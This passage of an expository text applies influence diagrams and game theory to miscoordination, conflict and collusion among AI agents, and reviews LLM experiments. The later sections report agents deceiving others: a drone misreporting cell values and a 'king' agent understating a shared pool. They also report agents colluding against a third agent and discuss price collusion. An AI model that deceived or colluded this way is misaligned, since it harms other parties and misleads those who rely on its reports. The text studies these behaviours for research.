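Economists study such choices in the theory of teams. Marschak and Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams*, look for efficient ways to provide information and divide it among decision-makers with common interests and beliefs. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* describes the central problem as choosing both what each decision can depend on and how to make it. On a diagram, this means choosing the information arrows and decision rules together. An extra arrow never lowers the best joint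 payoff, because the agent can ignore the added information, but sensors and messages use resources.

The graph alone can rule out some arrows, because an agent gains nothing from observing a variable that is d-separated from its payoff, given its decision and everything else it observes. Valuing any other arrow requires finding the best decision rules with and without it. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

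The theory also assumes that the members share a goal. Groves, an economist who worked on incentives in teams, points out that employees far down a large organisation may pursue objectives quite different from the organisation's, especially if its leaders can't monitor them. Giving AI agents identical rewards in training doesn't guarantee identical aims either.

Agents that can exchange messages may also still lack information that an arrow from the state would give them. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group has to pool what its members know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) formalises the task for large language models (LLMs) so that no agent can work out the right answer from its own information, but the group could by combining everything. *Consilience* (2026) summarises the results of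 HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Across 15 models, groups that had enough information between them persistently failed to put it together, and larger models or better reasoners weren't reliably more successful. Human groups have a similar weakness, since they spend more of their discussion on what everyone already knows.

### Good plans that don't fit together

If both agents can see the machine's state, each should match it. Matching is never worse than the alternative, whatever the other agent does, so they don't need to agree on anything. The two robots that need to use the same radio channel can still fail even though they have all the available information, because there are two best plans and they get 0 if they follow different ones.

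This suggests a test for whether a shared-payoff design needs a convention. A designer can list the best joint plans, counting only those whose rules respond well in every situation an agent could observe, and then combine one agent's rule from one plan with the other agent's rule from another. If the payoff falls, the agents need some way to pick the same plan.

A convention does this by acting as a common cause of the two decision rules. In the mechanised diagram, it might be a node for shared instructions, shared training data or a traffic law, with an arrow to each rule. The original diagram leaves it out. (Where agents ought to act independently, the same kind of node is a danger.)

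It may seem that a shared random signal would do just as well, such as a coin toss that both robots can see. If heads means high and tails means low, they always match. But they would also always match if both simply chose high every time. In any game with a shared payoff, a random signal $s$ can't beat the best fixed pair of rules:

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,V(\pi_1^s,\pi_2^s)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

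Here $V$ is the expected shared payoff, and $\pi_1^s$ and $\pi_2^s$ are the rules that the agents use when the signal is $s$. Each value of the signal selects one pair of rules, so the left side is an average over pairs, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The argument requires the signal to be independent of everything else that affects the payoff. A signal that revealed the machine's state, for example, could help the agents get a higher payoff.

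A coin toss is therefore useful only to agents that couldn't agree on a plan beforehand. Even then, both agents must link heads to the same channel, which is itself a convention. The d-separation check doesn't rule the coin out, because a coin that affects agent 1's choice is connected to agent 2's payoff.

Agents without an agreement may still coordinate if one option, known in game theory as a focal point, stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on tasks that include this kind of coordination. According to the paper, models and people may fail to coordinate with each other when they can't communicate much and different options stand out to them.

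In their report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues tested two language models that had learned different driving conventions. Each model controlled a car on a simulated two-lane road as an emergency vehicle approached from behind. GPT-4 Vision described the scene to the two models, both GPT-3.5, which chose actions such as moving to the right lane. The researchers had fine-tuned one model on US rules, which tell drivers to move right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. A run failed if the cars' moves conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

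The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, while a pair without fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The roads, available actions and goal were the same in both conditions, so the original diagram would also be the same. Hammond and colleagues didn't report a pair fine-tuned on the same country's rules, which would have shown how much of the increase came from fine-tuning itself. They describe the experiment as simple, without complex sensors or continuous control, and its models are now old. They expect such failures to persist mainly where agents must decide in a split second or where sending messages takes too many resources.

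### Messages also need a convention

Agents that share a payoff can coordinate easily if they can talk. Hammond and colleagues suggest that one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie. This is enough in the matching game, where the second robot can copy the first.

But a message about something hidden is different. In a variant of the machine example, agent 1 only shows agent 2 a red or blue light, and the pair earns 1 if agent 2's choice matches the state. This is a Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. If red means A and blue means B to both agents, they always earn 1, and the opposite code works equally well. If they use opposite codes, they always earn 0, which is worse than the average of 0.5 they would get if agent 2 ignored the light. In another equilibrium, agent 1 always shows red and agent 2 always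 chooses A. They earn 0.5 on average, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Agent 2 observes the light but not the state behind it, so agent 1's rule, which determines what red means, is relevant to agent 2's rule. The worker's rule is relevant to the hiring rule in the job market for the same reason. If agent 2 could also see the state, it could ignore the light.

Language models start with a shared code because they have all learned from human text, but it doesn't cover everything. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents must ground messages in the same way, connecting the words to the same actions or things, and that agents with different interfaces to the same tools may not do so. For example, two warehouse agents that number the loading bays from opposite ends could agree to meet at bay 1 and go to different places.

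### When messages can get lost

An unreliable channel can prevent coordination even when both agents understand the messages. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which two players have to coordinate but only one knows which game they are playing. In a version with simple numbers, the agents get 1 each if both keep to their usual plan on an ordinary day or both switch on a rare day. An agent that switches alone loses 2, and every other result is worth 0.

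Only agent 1 knows what kind of day it is. On a rare day, its computer sends a message to agent 2's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. Agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to one message in 100. Each agent can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

1. On an ordinary day, agent 1 stays, since switching can't earn it more.
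2. If agent 2 hears nothing, it is probably an ordinary day and agent 1 is staying, so agent 2 stays too.
3. Suppose that agent 1 sends the first message on a rare day and gets no confirmation. Either the message got lost or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because there is a confirmation to lose only if the message arrived. If agent 2 never got the message, it stays. Switching would therefore earn agent 1 at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so it stays and gets 0.
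4. If agent 2 has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, it faces the same odds about agent 1, so it stays as well.

The same reasoning applies after every confirmation, so neither agent ever switches, even if a hundred messages have gone through and both know that it is a rare day. Rubinstein argues that any finite chain of "I know that you know that I know" can leave the agents in a very different position from common knowledge, where the chain has no end. *Faulty Communication* finds that this result also holds with more realistic message timing and in some settings with more than two agents.

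One repair is to replace the chain of messages with a fork. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the riskier but more rewarding plan if messages fail rarely enough. With the numbers above, suppose the mediator messages each agent separately and each switches if it gets the message. An agent that gets the message can be 99% sure the other got it too, so switching is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. Switching remains worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of messages get lost.

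The result also depends on a difference between the agents' payoffs, because when one agent switches alone, only that agent loses. Suppose instead that both lose 2 whenever just one switches, and that agent 2 switches as soon as it gets a message. If agent 1 gets no confirmation, switching still earns about −0.51 on average, but staying now earns about −1. A team with one shared payoff can therefore switch on the first message, ignore the confirmations and average 0.97 on rare days. It still needs to settle on this rule beforehand, because never switching is also an equilibrium.

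### Copies that have to act differently

Giving the agents the same rule solves the matching game, but it can be the worst choice when they have to do different things. Suppose two agents both earn 1 if exactly one of them restarts a server, and 0 otherwise. Two copies of the same deterministic program, with the same observations, always make the same choice and earn 0. If each agent restarts the server with probability $p$, independently of the other, exactly one does so with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. If one agent is assigned to restart the server and the other to leave it alone, they earn 1 every time.

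The best fixed pair of rules earns 1 here as well, but identical copies can't use it because the two rules differ. A coin toss that both can see doesn't help, since they respond to it in the same way. They need a signal that differs between them. The designer could add a node for the role assignment, with an arrow to each decision, so that one copy observes "first" and the other "second".

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a general version of the limit. If $N$ agents independently use the same probabilities to choose among $K$ targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

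$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

The chance that the agents all choose different targets is 0.5 for two agents and two targets, and 2/9 for three of each. The chance that they all choose the same target can be 1, because they can all choose it with certainty.

Yuan and colleagues also tested copies of one language model collecting coloured balls without exchanging messages. Some balls counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if every agent chose them at the same time. With two agents, eight balls and ten steps, agents that had to split up never finished with the randomness in the model's output turned off. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't determine who should take which ball, so after each collision both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. More randomness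 sometimes helped them split up, but made them worse at choosing the same ball when they needed to.

Asking each agent to predict the other helped only partly. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones. Yuan and colleagues got much better results by having each agent work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, and then take the part for its role. This raised the success rate across all their ball-collecting, surveying and household tasks from 71.1% to 99.6%. A role label is useful if the agents also share a rule for turning it into an action.

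Other studies describe the same problem. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots that are midway between two charging bays and always head for the same one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that identical reasoning helps two copies of a model when they should make the same choice and hurts them when they should make different ones. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM agents working together without set roles or workflows often do redundant work.

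### Experiments that vary the communication

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, changed the communication between agents while keeping the model the same. They used the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork at once, each agent holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. In the message conditions, all the agents wrote to the whole group at the same time, for one or more rounds, before acting. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

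| Condition | Episodes | Deadlocks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90.0% | 74–97% |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70–95% |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0% | 0–16% |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 1–24% |
| No messages, but a grabbing order based on seat number | 20 | 0.0% | 0–16% |

A single round of messages had no clear effect, probably because agents that write at the same moment with similar information have the same difficulty coordinating their messages as their actions. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think further rounds let the agents settle on different intentions. A diagram therefore needs a separate message node for each round, because one that records only whether a channel exists would miss the difference between one round and three. Seat numbers had the same effect as further rounds without any messages, because agents in even seats reached right first and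 those in odd seats reached left.

Prompting agents to think about what the others would do also cut deadlocks to 5%, which is better than expected from the poor predictions in Yuan and colleagues' ball task. But the samples are small, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested extra rounds on only one model, the one that did worst without messages. Without messages, the other four models deadlocked in 25% to 77% of episodes, while agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%.

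Letting the agents act one at a time, so that each sees what the previous ones did, eliminated deadlocks for Gemini and two other models. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of episodes, largely because its agents kept waiting. The extra information arrows make the problem easy only for agents that respond well to what they see.

Coordination in larger groups also depends on who can message whom. *AgentsNet* (2025) lists lower bounds from distributed computing on the number of message rounds a task needs. When all agents have to agree on one value, the minimum grows with the number of links between the two most distant agents, because information has to cross the whole network. It grows far more slowly when neighbours only have to choose different colours. With the model held fixed, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) found in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs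 Multi-Agent LLM Performance* that coordination success in large groups fell from above 90% to below 30% when the network didn't suit the task.

Some of the largest gains from messages come in games where the players almost share a payoff. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer for each player. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study with four players, each of which could send one word before choosing. The messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% among four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in a group of two pairs, each from one model family. The pairs' higher starting point is what one would expect if related models share more of a convention.

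Messages help agents coordinate less reliably when their interests differ more. In a game from *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), two players want to match but prefer different options, and GPT-4o coordinated less well with messages than without. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares public and private messages in groups whose members can gain by defecting. Average cooperation was 59% without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with only private ones. For Gemini, private messages lowered cooperation from 55.5% to 31.5% because they allowed side deals and promises that nobody could enforce.

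## Conflict: decisions that reach each other's payoffs

Agents that share a payoff need only the right information and compatible plans, but agents with separate payoffs can have both and still waste something they all want. Hammond and colleagues call this conflict, which they define as an outcome off the Pareto frontier. Their definition doesn't involve graphs, but we can show with a short argument that conflict can't arise in some graphs if the agents choose well.

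### Whose decisions reach whose payoffs

The "reach graph" has one node for each agent, and an arrow from agent A to agent B if a directed path in the diagram leads from one of A's decisions to one of B's payoffs. The path can pass through chance events, messages or other agents' decisions. The reach graph differs from the relevance graph, which shows whose rule an agent has to know to choose well. For example, a decision that harms an agent that can do nothing about it reaches that agent's payoff without changing its best choice.

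Suppose the reach graph has no arrows between agents. A variable's probabilities depend only on its own table and on the tables and rules upstream of it, so each agent's expected payoff depends on its own rules alone. An agent that chooses its best rules gets the highest expected payoff that any combination of rules could give it. If every agent does this, no change of rules could make anyone better off, and the outcome is on the frontier.

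Now suppose that there are arrows but no loop. We can number the agents so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. Agent $k$'s expected payoff is then $V_k(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)$, which depends on its own rules and those of the agents before it. Assume that each agent has exactly one best set of rules, given what the earlier agents do. (Rules that differ only in situations that never arise count as the same.) Take any combination of rules that leaves no agent worse off than selfish play does:

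1. Agent 1's payoff depends only on its own rules, so it must still be using its one best set.
2. With agent 1's rules unchanged, agent 2 faces the same choice as before, so it must also be using its best set.
3. The same goes for agent 3 and everyone after it, so the combination is the one we started with.

Selfish play is therefore on the frontier again, and conflict between agents that choose well requires a loop in the reach graph. The loop can pass through more than two agents. For example, if three agents form a loop and each can give up 1 to save the next agent 3, all three would gain 2 if they all did so, but none of them has a reason to.

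An awkward consequence of the argument is that an outcome can fall well short of the highest total payoff without counting as conflict. Suppose a data-processing agent can run a large job at noon, which earns it 3, or at night, which earns it 2. A customer-service agent on the same servers earns 1 if the job runs at noon and 6 if it runs at night, and nothing it does affects the processing agent. The processing agent chooses noon, so the total is 4 when it could have been 8. But running the job at night would lower the processing agent's payoff by 1, so the noon outcome is on the Pareto frontier and doesn't count as conflict.

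Suppose the service agent can now transfer points to the processing agent. If it paid 2 and the job ran at night, both would end up with 4, which beats 3 and 1. The payment reaches the processing agent's payoff, so each agent now has a decision that reaches the other's payoff. But if the service agent has to pay first and nothing binds the processing agent, the processing agent would keep the points and still run the job at noon, so the service agent doesn't pay. The customers get the same slow service as before, but the case now counts as conflict.

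The definition measures waste rather than harm. This is defensible, because if every change would make someone worse off, the agents haven't missed a chance to cooperate, and someone has to judge who should bear the loss. But a designer who checks only for loops will miss one-sided harm, including all harm to people who have a utility node but no decisions, so each harmful arrow in the reach graph needs its own check.

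The assumption of a single best choice matters too. If the processing agent earned 3 at either time, it might run the job at noon, which would lower the service agent's payoff by 5 and benefit nobody. That outcome is off the frontier even though there is no loop. Even a tiny penalty for running at noon would break the tie. An agent that makes mistakes can also leave the frontier on its own.

### Why a loop is not enough

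The matching game also has a loop, because each robot's choice of channel reaches the other's payoff, but any failure there is miscoordination. In the dilemma, switching also moves the two agents' payoffs in opposite directions. Switching from high to low always raises an agent's own payoff and lowers the other's by more, so both end up with 1 when each could have had 3.

When agents choose amounts, such as how many requests to send to a shared server, a loop is more likely to cause trouble. Suppose that two agents choose amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$, that their payoffs vary smoothly, and that neither is at the limit of what it can choose. In equilibrium, a small change in an agent's own amount has no first-order effect on its payoff, or it would have made the change already. If both amounts change slightly, the payoffs therefore change by

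$$dV_1=\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial a_2}\,da_2,\qquad dV_2=\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial a_1}\,da_1$$

If neither derivative is zero, we can choose the directions of the two changes so that both agents gain, which means the equilibrium is off the frontier. With a shared payoff, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the same function, so both derivatives are zero in equilibrium and this gain disappears. Separate payoffs, a loop and finely adjustable choices will therefore usually produce at least a little conflict, though it may be too small to be worth fixing.

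### A buyer with a private value

Hidden information can also keep agents off the frontier. Suppose a buyer values a good at 4 or 10 with equal probability, and a seller who has no use for the good makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer accepts any price up to its value. The reach graph has a loop, because the offer affects the buyer's payoff and the buyer's answer affects the seller's.

If no information arrow runs from the buyer's value to the offer, the seller can ask 4 and always sell, or ask 10 and sell half the time. The seller asks 10, because that earns 5 on average rather than 4. The total gain is also 5, since the buyer never gains anything. Half the time, a good worth 4 to the buyer stays with a seller who doesn't want it, although any price between 0 and 4 would leave both better off. With the arrow, the seller asks exactly what the good is worth to the buyer and always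 sells. The total gain rises to 7 on average, all of which goes to the seller.

Even without the arrow, both would do better on average if the seller always asked 6 and the buyer always paid it. The seller would get 6 and the buyer 1. But a buyer who values the good at 4 won't pay 6 for it.

Letting the buyer tell the seller its value would not help. If the seller believed the report, every buyer would say 4 and the seller would earn only 4, so the seller does better to ignore the report and keep asking 10. No code of messages would solve this, because a buyer with a value of 10 would send whichever message brought the lower price. In the signalling game, the red and blue lights could replace an information arrow only because both agents wanted the message to be accurate.

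Hammond and colleagues describe the same problem with a used car, whose owner wants to reveal its true condition but can't expect a buyer to believe them. One remedy is to let buyers prove what they would pay. The seller would then ask 4 from anyone who proved a value of 4 and 10 from everyone else, and the total would be 7. Hammond and colleagues also point to research on agents that reveal private information only under a guarantee that it won't leave them worse off. They suggest that this may be easier for AI systems, whose code others can inspect. Another remedy is to let the buyer make the offer. The buyer would offer next to nothing, the seller would accept, and the total would again be 7, though the buyer would now get nearly all of it.

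Hammond and colleagues note that when both sides have private values, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens, and that making the agents more capable doesn't remove the problem on its own.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how language-model agents bargain with unequal information. A supplier and a purchaser had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. The supplier knew its own cost, and the researchers varied what it knew about the purchaser. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were 40 and 120 in one setting, and 70 and 150 in the other. When the supplier could see the limit, its share of the available gain rose as high as 56% in the first setting and 68% in the second. In the second setting, the agents almost never reached a deal when the supplier knew only that the purchaser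 was in a hurry and had no alternative. Such a supplier has reason to push harder but doesn't know how far it can go. An arrow that gives an agent only part of the relevant information can therefore be worse than no arrow, although in a team with one payoff an extra arrow never lowers the best achievable result.

### When a false message is deception

Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception in causal games in a way that can be checked against a diagram. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent doesn't believe. Beliefs and intentions are hard to observe in an AI system, so they define both by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true. It intends an effect if guaranteeing that effect would make it willing to switch to a different decision rule.

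*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the definitions with a signalling game. A defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and only the defender knows which. It can defend or retreat, and an attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. In equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. We can test the defender's intention by fixing the attacker's rule at "never attack". A weak defender would then rather retreat, so it was defending in order to prevent an attack. When the attacker doesn't attack, it acts as though the defender were strong. A weak defender knows this is false, so it has deceived the attacker.

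Other definitions don't include such a test. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) counts as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title starts from theories of animal signalling and requires that the false belief benefit the system. The causal account is harder to apply because it requires working out what the agent would do if the other's response were fixed. In a simulated system, a designer can test this by experiment.

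Huang and colleagues ran a test in which one agent had the means and a motive to deceive. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2. In each round a coordinator named some target cells, but only drone 1 received the list and the true values. Drone 1 passed these to drone 2, which chose a cell first, and then drone 1 chose from the rest. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

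Drone 1 misreported some values in all eight four-round runs. The share of false values ranged from 37.5% to 75% and averaged 56.2%. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. All the runs used the same set-up, so they don't show how much drone 1 would misreport if it had no score of its own. Huang and colleagues also didn't fix drone 2's choices to see whether drone 1 would stop lying, as the causal definition would require.

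In one example printed in detail, the columns for true and reported values seem to be the wrong way round, since the cells that the text describes as valuable have low true values in the table. If the columns are switched back, drone 1 collected 2 in every round and drone 2 collected 1. With honest reports, drone 2 would have collected the 2 each time and drone 1 the 1. The team's total would have been the same, and it was the highest available. The deception changed only how that total was divided, so the outcome is on the frontier, and a designer could not detect the problem from the team's score alone.

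### Sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests 15 models in GovSim, the best-known simulation of conflict among language-model agents. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if it falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock lasts and each gets 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20 tons.

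Seven of the 13 models in the main results averaged almost exactly 20. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Emptying the lake is a poor choice even for a selfish agent that plans ahead, and Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. GovSim therefore measured foresight as well as conflict. Conflict is easier to see in a variation where the survival rate fell to 33.3% after a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had been cooperating.

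Those models are now old, and later studies have changed the game, so their scores aren't directly comparable with GovSim's. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a game where each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round from a lake. When fish were plentiful, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds, and 52.5% did so without any agent starving. When the agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, the share without starvation rose to 75%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

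In Rehm's harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Unless the group has saved enough, someone has to lose, so some points on the frontier involve a loss for one agent. The groups usually did far worse. With laws, fewer than one agent survived on average, and only 2.5% of runs lasted without starvation. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member and then voted them down. In a controlled test, a removal law passed 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The two versions also differ in timing, but the result suggests that agents may agree more easily to a harmful rule before they know whom it will harm.

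The incentives are clearer in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), where four agents share a pool of \$120 and each can take up to \$30 a round. An agent gets a third of a point for each dollar it takes, and all four agents get a quarter of a point for each dollar left. An agent that takes a dollar therefore gains a twelfth of a point, and each of the others loses a quarter. In a single round, selfish agents would all take \$30 and get 10 points each, although they would get 30 each if they all took nothing. Over 12 rounds they have a reason to hold back, because what they leave doubles, up to \$120.

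Borah then gave one agent more power. Six models played each version five times, with copies of the same model in all four roles:

| Version | What changes in the diagram | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | – | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | One agent sees the others' choices and moves last | 14 of 30 |
| King | The last mover can also take everything that is left | 7 of 30 |
| King who reports | The others see only the king's statement of the pool's size | 4 of 30 |

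The boss has the same limit of \$30 as everyone else, so a few information arrows and a later move were enough to halve the number of runs that lasted. The role names also changed, but Borah repeated the king version with neutral labels on two models and got nearly the same results. In the last version, the king misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

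GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a test on choosing a sustainable amount, but its groups still collapsed in the first round when one agent was king, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these collapses. Borah's agents couldn't talk to each other, though, and leadership can help groups whose agents do talk. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a version of GovSim with elections, elected leaders raised survival time by 128.6% and a measure of the group's welfare by 55.4%. These leaders proposed policies, but each agent still chose its own catch.

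### Unpopular jobs and cheap computing time

Conflict can also arise over who does the work. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project, which failed unless each agent took a different step. They spoke in turn and could see what the others had claimed. When one step had a reward of 1 for four hours' work and the others had rewards of 4 or 5, two of three runs failed. With two such low-reward steps, all three runs failed. The agents knew that an unclaimed step would make the project fail, but each waited for another to take the low-reward work. These failures are off the frontier if even the worst step leaves the agent who does it better off than a failed project would.

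With three runs per condition, the numbers are only suggestive. Two of three runs also failed, with fairly similar steps, when the instructions mentioned the system's interest without saying what would make the project fail, and one of three failed when the instructions did say this.

Huang and colleagues also had three agents, A, B and C, compete for time on one processor. Each had a ten-hour job in two stages, and only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to alternate and use up all the cheap hours. Both finished, while B couldn't afford even its first stage at the higher price.

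Huang and colleagues classify this as a failure. Yet the rules of the experiment imply that no agent would have finished if the three had taken turns. Their first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none could have paid full price for a second stage. Any schedule that gave B a cheap stage would have taken hours from A or C. The outcome is therefore on the frontier, and it is objectionable because two agents helped each other at the expense of the third.

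## Collusion: paths that let decisions move together at a third party's cost

A search for conflict would miss what happened in the processor experiment, where two agents helped each other at the expense of a third. To find such cases, we can turn Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion into three conditions on a diagram:

1. A path joins the agents' decisions, or the rules behind those decisions, and the agents' gain depends on that path.
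2. The agents do better as a group than they would under the play that the designer intended.
3. The payoff of a principal or third party lies downstream of the agents' decisions, and it falls.

### What the conditions include and exclude

Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the systems that determine them, which can happen through a common cause as well as through communication. On a diagram, we look for this as open paths between the decisions, but such paths often exist without collusion. If two petrol stations buy from the same refinery, its price is a common cause of theirs, so their prices will rise and fall together even if they compete fiercely. We therefore treat outside factors such as costs as observed, which blocks these paths, and look for any that remain.

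The second condition needs a baseline. Nobody would call it collusion when two salespeople at one firm share leads, because their employer wants them to, even though a path joins their decisions and they may win business from a rival firm. If the baseline is the intended play, they gain nothing relative to it. The designer's choice of baseline therefore determines which cooperation counts as unwanted.

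The third condition depends on the direction of the effect as well as on whether a path exists. If two phone makers agree to use the same charger, there is a path from their decisions to their customers' payoff, but the customers gain. In the pricing dilemma, the customers' payoff falls from 0 to −6 when both sellers price high.

Several agents can harm third parties without colluding. Suppose two sales agents work for separate shops, and each can add a needless warranty to an order. Each warranty earns the agent 1 and costs the customer 2, whatever the other agent does. Both agents add warranties and gain while the customers lose, but no path joins the agents, and each is acting on its own bad incentive. If they could send each other messages, there would be a path, but removing it would change nothing because each would still add warranties. This is why collusion requires the agents' gain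 to depend on the path. In this case, a designer could solve the problem by no longer paying commission on warranties.

Two sellers can collude even when their prices are statistically independent. Suppose one developer writes both sellers' pricing programs and, to keep prices high, makes each program always charge the high price. Because these prices are constant, they are independent, and the diagram of the decisions has no open path between them. In the mechanised diagram, however, the developer's choice is a common cause of the two decision rules. If each seller had chosen the best rule for itself, both would have priced low, so the gain depends on the common cause and this is collusion. If the sellers had each settled on "always high" by mistake, their prices would be the same, but no path would join the rules and it wouldn't be collusion. A designer therefore has to look for paths between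 the rules as well as between the decisions.

Constant rules can also come to match through selection. Suppose a company creates many pairs of pricing agents, tosses a coin for each agent to decide whether it always prices high or always prices low, and keeps only the most profitable pairs. Two high-price sellers earn 6 between them, a mixed pair earns 5 and two low-price sellers earn 2, so every surviving pair prices high. The agents never communicated, and the coin tosses were independent. But a pair's total profit is a collider, and selecting on a collider makes its causes depend on each other. Training that rewards agents for their joint profit can have the same effect.

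### Prices that respond to past prices

In a single round of the pricing dilemma, both sellers price low. But sellers usually meet again and can see what the other charged last time. We draw this by repeating the decisions and payoffs for each round and adding information arrows from past prices to present decisions. One seller's price in round 1 then affects the other's price in round 2, which affects the first seller's profit, even if the sellers exchange no messages.

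Suppose that each seller prices high as long as nobody has ever priced low, and otherwise prices low forever. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because sellers prefer to be paid sooner, or because they might not meet again. If both sellers keep to the rule, each earns 3 in every round, which is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total. A seller that undercuts the other earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if

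$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3\ge 5-4\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\tfrac12$$

The threat is credible because once both prices are low, neither seller gains by raising its own. Even a two-round price war can deter undercutting. Undercutting gains a seller 2 immediately, and the price war costs it 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the threat is sufficient if $\delta+\delta^2\ge 1$, which requires a discount factor $\delta$ of at least about 0.62.

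When both sellers charge high prices, they gain and their customers lose. This gain depends on the arrows from past prices. If every path from one seller's price to the other's later decisions is deleted, a seller's current price can't affect what the other charges later. Pricing low then earns more in the current round (5 instead of 3 if the other seller prices high, 1 instead of 0 if the other prices low) and doesn't reduce later profits. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore that both sellers price low in every round, whatever the discount factor. With the paths in place, always pricing low is still an equilibrium, so the paths make collusion possible but not certain.

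A designer who draws the rounds one after another can easily miss this kind of collusion. An influence diagram has a finite number of nodes, so it has a last round. Both sellers price low in that round because they have no future profits to protect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A ten-round diagram would therefore predict low prices throughout, even for sellers that expect to compete for years.

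One remedy is to draw a single round and add the value of future business to each seller's payoff. With a discount factor of 0.75, each seller gets 12 if both price high and 4 if both price low. If only one prices high, it gets 3 and the seller that undercuts it gets 8. This turns the dilemma into a game with two equilibria, one where both price high and one where both price low.

### Hiding the rival's price

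Deleting the price feed, so that neither seller can see what the other charges, would make no difference in this example. A seller that prices high earns 3 if the other does the same and nothing if the other undercuts it, so it can infer the other's price from its own sales. The path now runs from the rival's price through the seller's sales to its next decision, and the threat works at the same discount factor as before. The economist George Stigler similarly argued in the 1960s that firms can infer a rival's secret price cuts from their own sales.

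Real sales also fall for other reasons. Suppose that in each round there is a probability $q$ of a slump, in which neither seller has any customers. A seller that prices high and sells nothing can't tell whether there was a slump or the other undercut it, so it has to start a price war either way. Let $V$ be the value of pricing high together and $W$ the value of a permanent price war. Undercutting pays off only if there is no slump. It then gains the seller 2 and costs it $\delta(V-W)$, so high prices can last only if $\delta(V-W)\ge 2$. A high-price round without a slump earns 2 more than a price-war round and keeps prices high for the next one, so

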